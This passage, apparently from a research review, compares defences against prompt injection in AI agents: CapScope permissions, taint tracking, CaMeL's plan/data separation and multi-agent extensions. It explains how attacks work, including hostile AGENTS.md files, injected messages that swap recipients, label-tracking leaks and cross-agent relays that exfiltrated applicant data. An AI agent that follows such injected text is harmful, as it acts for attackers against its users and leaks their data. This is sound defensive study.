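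| Permissions | Attacks that succeeded | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 | 72 | 145 s |
| List of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 s |
| One policy for the task | 33 | 68 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 | 68 | 316 s |

The list of forbidden actions had almost no effect, but the researchers had chosen attacks that look like normal project work, which are the hardest for such a list to stop. The list might have worked against cruder attacks.

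CapScope didn't make the model harder to mislead. The model requested the attacker's action in 34 of the 75 runs, and the harness blocked it in nearly all of those. The main drawbacks were extra time and a few failed repairs. Some of the extra time came from the model trying again after refusals, though Bouras and colleagues didn't measure how much each cause contributed. Seven runs counted as failed repairs, two of them because the predicted permissions were too narrow. In two others, the runner found the right correction but it never reached the patcher. The remaining three passed their tests but exceeded the time limit.

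All three successful attacks came through the rule file, `AGENTS.md`. Bouras and colleagues explain that an agent can receive broader permissions than its job needs, or hostile text can influence how the main agent describes a job and therefore which permissions it grants. CapScope also can't control what a permitted command does once it runs. Running the tests executes the project's own code, and if an attacker wrote some of that code, only a sandbox can contain it. Search commands may read files outside the permitted folders, so CapScope doesn't keep secrets confidential.

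The tasks are much smaller than most professional work, and the attacks weren't adapted to CapScope. An attacker who knew how it worked would concentrate on `AGENTS.md` and on actions the patcher is allowed to take.

### Tracking information while an agent works

Permissions restrict what an agent may do, whatever its reason for doing it. Information-flow tracking instead tracks where the content of a call came from. With such tracking, an agent might be allowed to read web pages and send email, but not to send email to an address that came from a web page.

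Taint trackers follow copied data, so they fail when a model rewrites the data. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes two further difficulties. A web page can cause an agent to call a different tool without any of the page's words appearing in the call. An agent can also save hostile text to its memory and act on it days later, when a tracker that covers only one session no longer has a record of the source.

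NeuroTaint builds a graph of everything the agent read, stored and did. It compares the meaning of a suspicious call with the meaning of earlier sources, so a paraphrase doesn't hide the connection. If it finds no similarity, it tests whether the agent would still have made the call if the source had contained something neutral. If the agent's decision changes, that is evidence that the source influenced the call.

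On 400 scenarios, 92.1 per cent of NeuroTaint's alarms were correct, and it found 93.5 per cent of the flows it should have. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 0.928 out of 1, compared with 0.522 for FIDES, an earlier tracker. FIDES mainly detects that data could pass from one tool to another, so it misses influence without copying and influence across sessions. Cai and colleagues built the benchmark around these cases, which favours their system.

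The larger limitation is that NeuroTaint examines the log after the agent has finished, so an investigator can use it to find which web page caused a leak but not to prevent the leak. Someone also has to decide whether each flow it reports was harmful, since users often want the agent to summarise a web page.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), combines information-flow tracking with a plan that untrusted text can't change. It builds on the Dual LLM pattern, which Willison described in April 2023. In that pattern, one model can use tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a second model that has no tools.

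*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains the procedure with a short plan for an assistant that has been asked to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and tell him the meeting is at three.

First, the planning model sees the request and the descriptions of the tools, but none of the messages. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python, roughly like this:

```
messages = read_channel("general")
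address = ask_reader("Find Bob's address", messages)
send_message(address, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

An interpreter then runs the program. It reads the channel and stores the result as `messages`, without showing it to the planning model. On the second line, it gives the messages to the reading model, which can't call any tool and returns an email address.

The interpreter labels every value with its source and who may read it. The text "Meeting at 3pm" came from the user, while `address` came from the channel through the reading model. Before sending the message, the interpreter passes the call and these labels to a security policy, a short function written in advance that allows or rejects the call.

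Suppose an attacker posts an instruction in the channel to forward all its messages to a stranger. In an ordinary agent, the model reads this instruction and can act on it. In CaMeL, only the reading model sees it. The plan has no step that forwards messages, and the attacker can't add one because the planning model has already finished its work.

CaMeL uses a form of control-flow integrity. It restricts tool calls to those in a plan, much as RockJIT restricted jumps to destinations in a table. A general-purpose agent has no fixed order of calls to enforce, so CaMeL creates one for each request.

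### Wrong values within a permitted plan

The attacker can still mislead the reading model into returning the wrong address. The plan then runs exactly as written and sends the attacker the meeting time. A policy could reject every recipient that came from an untrusted source, but it would also reject Bob's real address, which came from the same channel and has the same label. The label records where a value came from, which doesn't show whether the value is correct.

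Policies are more useful when the content is confidential. If the message contained a private document, a policy could require that the recipient already has permission to read it. The attacker's address would fail that check whatever its source. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical treatment of such systems, analyses a similar email. In that example, an injected instruction can't alter the subject or the body, and the recipient's address keeps its untrusted label.

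Without labels, even a system with two separate models can leak private data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the example of a plan that shows the reading model both an email and the user's private notes, then sends the model's reply. An instruction in the email can make the model quote the notes. Labels prevent this because a reply derived from private notes is also labelled private, so the system rejects the request to send it. But the notes still leak if the attacker can see the contents of the rejected request.

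An attacker can also influence which branch of a plan runs. If the plan sends a refund when a customer's letter reports a fault, anyone can trigger the refund by writing such a letter. CaMeL permits this because the planning model included the refund in the plan.

Peters-Gill and colleagues discuss a subtler flaw that the LLMbda researchers found in how CaMeL tracks labels. A program might set `approved` to "no" and change it to "yes" only if an untrusted document contains a certain word. If the word is missing, the program skips the second assignment, so `approved` can keep its trusted label even though its value depends on the document. The researchers also showed that letting the planner retry after a rejected call can reveal information about the data that caused the rejection. Developers could correct both implementation faults without abandoning the design.

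Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the plan before any tool runs. It converts the plan's code into a diagram of possible steps and tests the diagram against rules such as "never disconnect a computer before someone has confirmed the alert". If the plan breaks a rule, CaMeLoT sends the sequence of steps that broke it back to the planning model, which tries again. The check can reject some safe plans, and it can't determine in advance which values the reading model will return.

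### CaMeL's results and its cost

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that the defence eliminated nearly all attacks in the original evaluation on AgentDojo, with comparable task performance. The table shows how often attacks succeeded in the 2026 experiments by Peters-Gill and colleagues, who used a version of AgentDojo in which one agent delegates work to others.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
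|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The few attacks that succeeded in the middle column exploited the boundary between agents. An agent protected by CaMeL treats the data it reads as untrusted, but it may copy that data into a request to another agent. The second agent's planning model treats the whole request as a trusted instruction and adds the attacker's step to its plan. In one demonstration, a hostile database entry passed through two agents without altering their plans, then caused a third to email job applicants' details to an outsider. Multi-CaMeL prevents this by sending the instruction and the data separately, so the second agent's planning model receives only the instruction.

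On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered completion by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest. Most of the failures occurred because the planner had to produce the full plan before seeing any data, so it could not add a step when a tool's result showed that one was needed.

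None of the attacks in this benchmark worked on GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so for that model the results show CaMeL's drawbacks but not its benefit. Measuring the benefit would require stronger attacks. The experiments also used no security policies, so they tested only whether an attacker could change the plan. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, had helped design CaMeL.

### Why coding is hard to plan in advance

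*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) points out that developers have applied such plans only to simple settings, where the agent has a few tools and knows the effects of each one. A shell offers practically unlimited actions.

What a task requires may also be unclear at the start. When a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test, the cause may be in the tested function, a settings file or an outdated package. The agent finds out by reading files and error messages that an attacker may have written. A planner that can't see these files and messages would have to anticipate every possibility. Looking first also improves the work. In *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (2026), requiring agents to gather enough evidence from a project before editing it raised the share of tasks they solved on a standard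 benchmark by 4.8 to 11.8 percentage points.

A general plan could run the test, have the model that reads the files propose a correction, save the correction and run the test again. The plan would then execute code written by a model that has seen the attacker's text. The attacker doesn't need to change the plan, because the correction is a value within it and can be a complete program. A policy against running code derived from untrusted files would stop the attack, but it would also prevent the repair, since every correction depends on the files it corrects.

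*Twin Agent* (2026) tries a different division of work for agents that fix GitHub issues. One agent reads the issue, which a stranger may have written, and suggests commands that the system doesn't execute. The other can run commands and edit the project but never sees the issue's text. That agent still reads the project's files and the output of its commands, so it's less clear how the design would help if hostile text were there instead.

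CapScope avoids much of the planning problem by setting permissions in advance and leaving the order of steps open. The agent can react to what it finds, as long as someone predicted which files and commands it would need. That is easy for a one-line repair but much harder for a change that affects hundreds of files.

### Better models or enforced limits

Anthropic made auto mode the default partly because none of 720 injection attempts succeeded in a test. Supporters of this approach can argue that a capable model with a monitor stops almost all known attacks and lets the agent keep its tools. Developers who find the restrictions tiresome will turn them off and lose the protection.

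The evidence for this position comes mostly from fixed attacks. It lacks long tests by attackers who can study a particular product and revise their methods, and the public competition suggests that such attackers find attacks that work. A good result also applies to only one version of a model, so the vendor has to repeat the test after every update. A low average attack success rate gives limited reassurance to the maintainer of a popular project, who faces attackers with time to keep trying.

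Those who trust only enforced limits object that instructions and training provide no formal guarantee. *Open Challenges* makes this argument, and David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre similarly doubted that anyone would ever fully fix prompt injection. A harness rejects any action it lacks permission for, however persuasive the text was.

There is hardly any evidence of how well these defences work in realistic programming. CapScope's test used five small repairs and one inexpensive model, and CaMeL's tests simulated office work. The defences' guarantees also assume that the harness has no bugs and that someone wrote suitable policies, and they don't cover harmful actions that the policies permit.

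Rehberger's attack with a substituted Python module is hard to defend against because it needs no injected instruction and uses a command that a system like CapScope would probably have allowed. A sandbox could have limited the damage, but only if it contained nothing valuable.

Bouras and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches. In their experiment, the harness let the harmful action through in three of the 34 runs in which the model requested it. If a better model requested such actions in only 1 per cent of runs and the harness let the same share through, about one run in 1,100 would end in a successful attack. That estimate assumes that attacks that mislead the better model are no more likely to fall within its permissions than those in the experiment, which nobody has tested.
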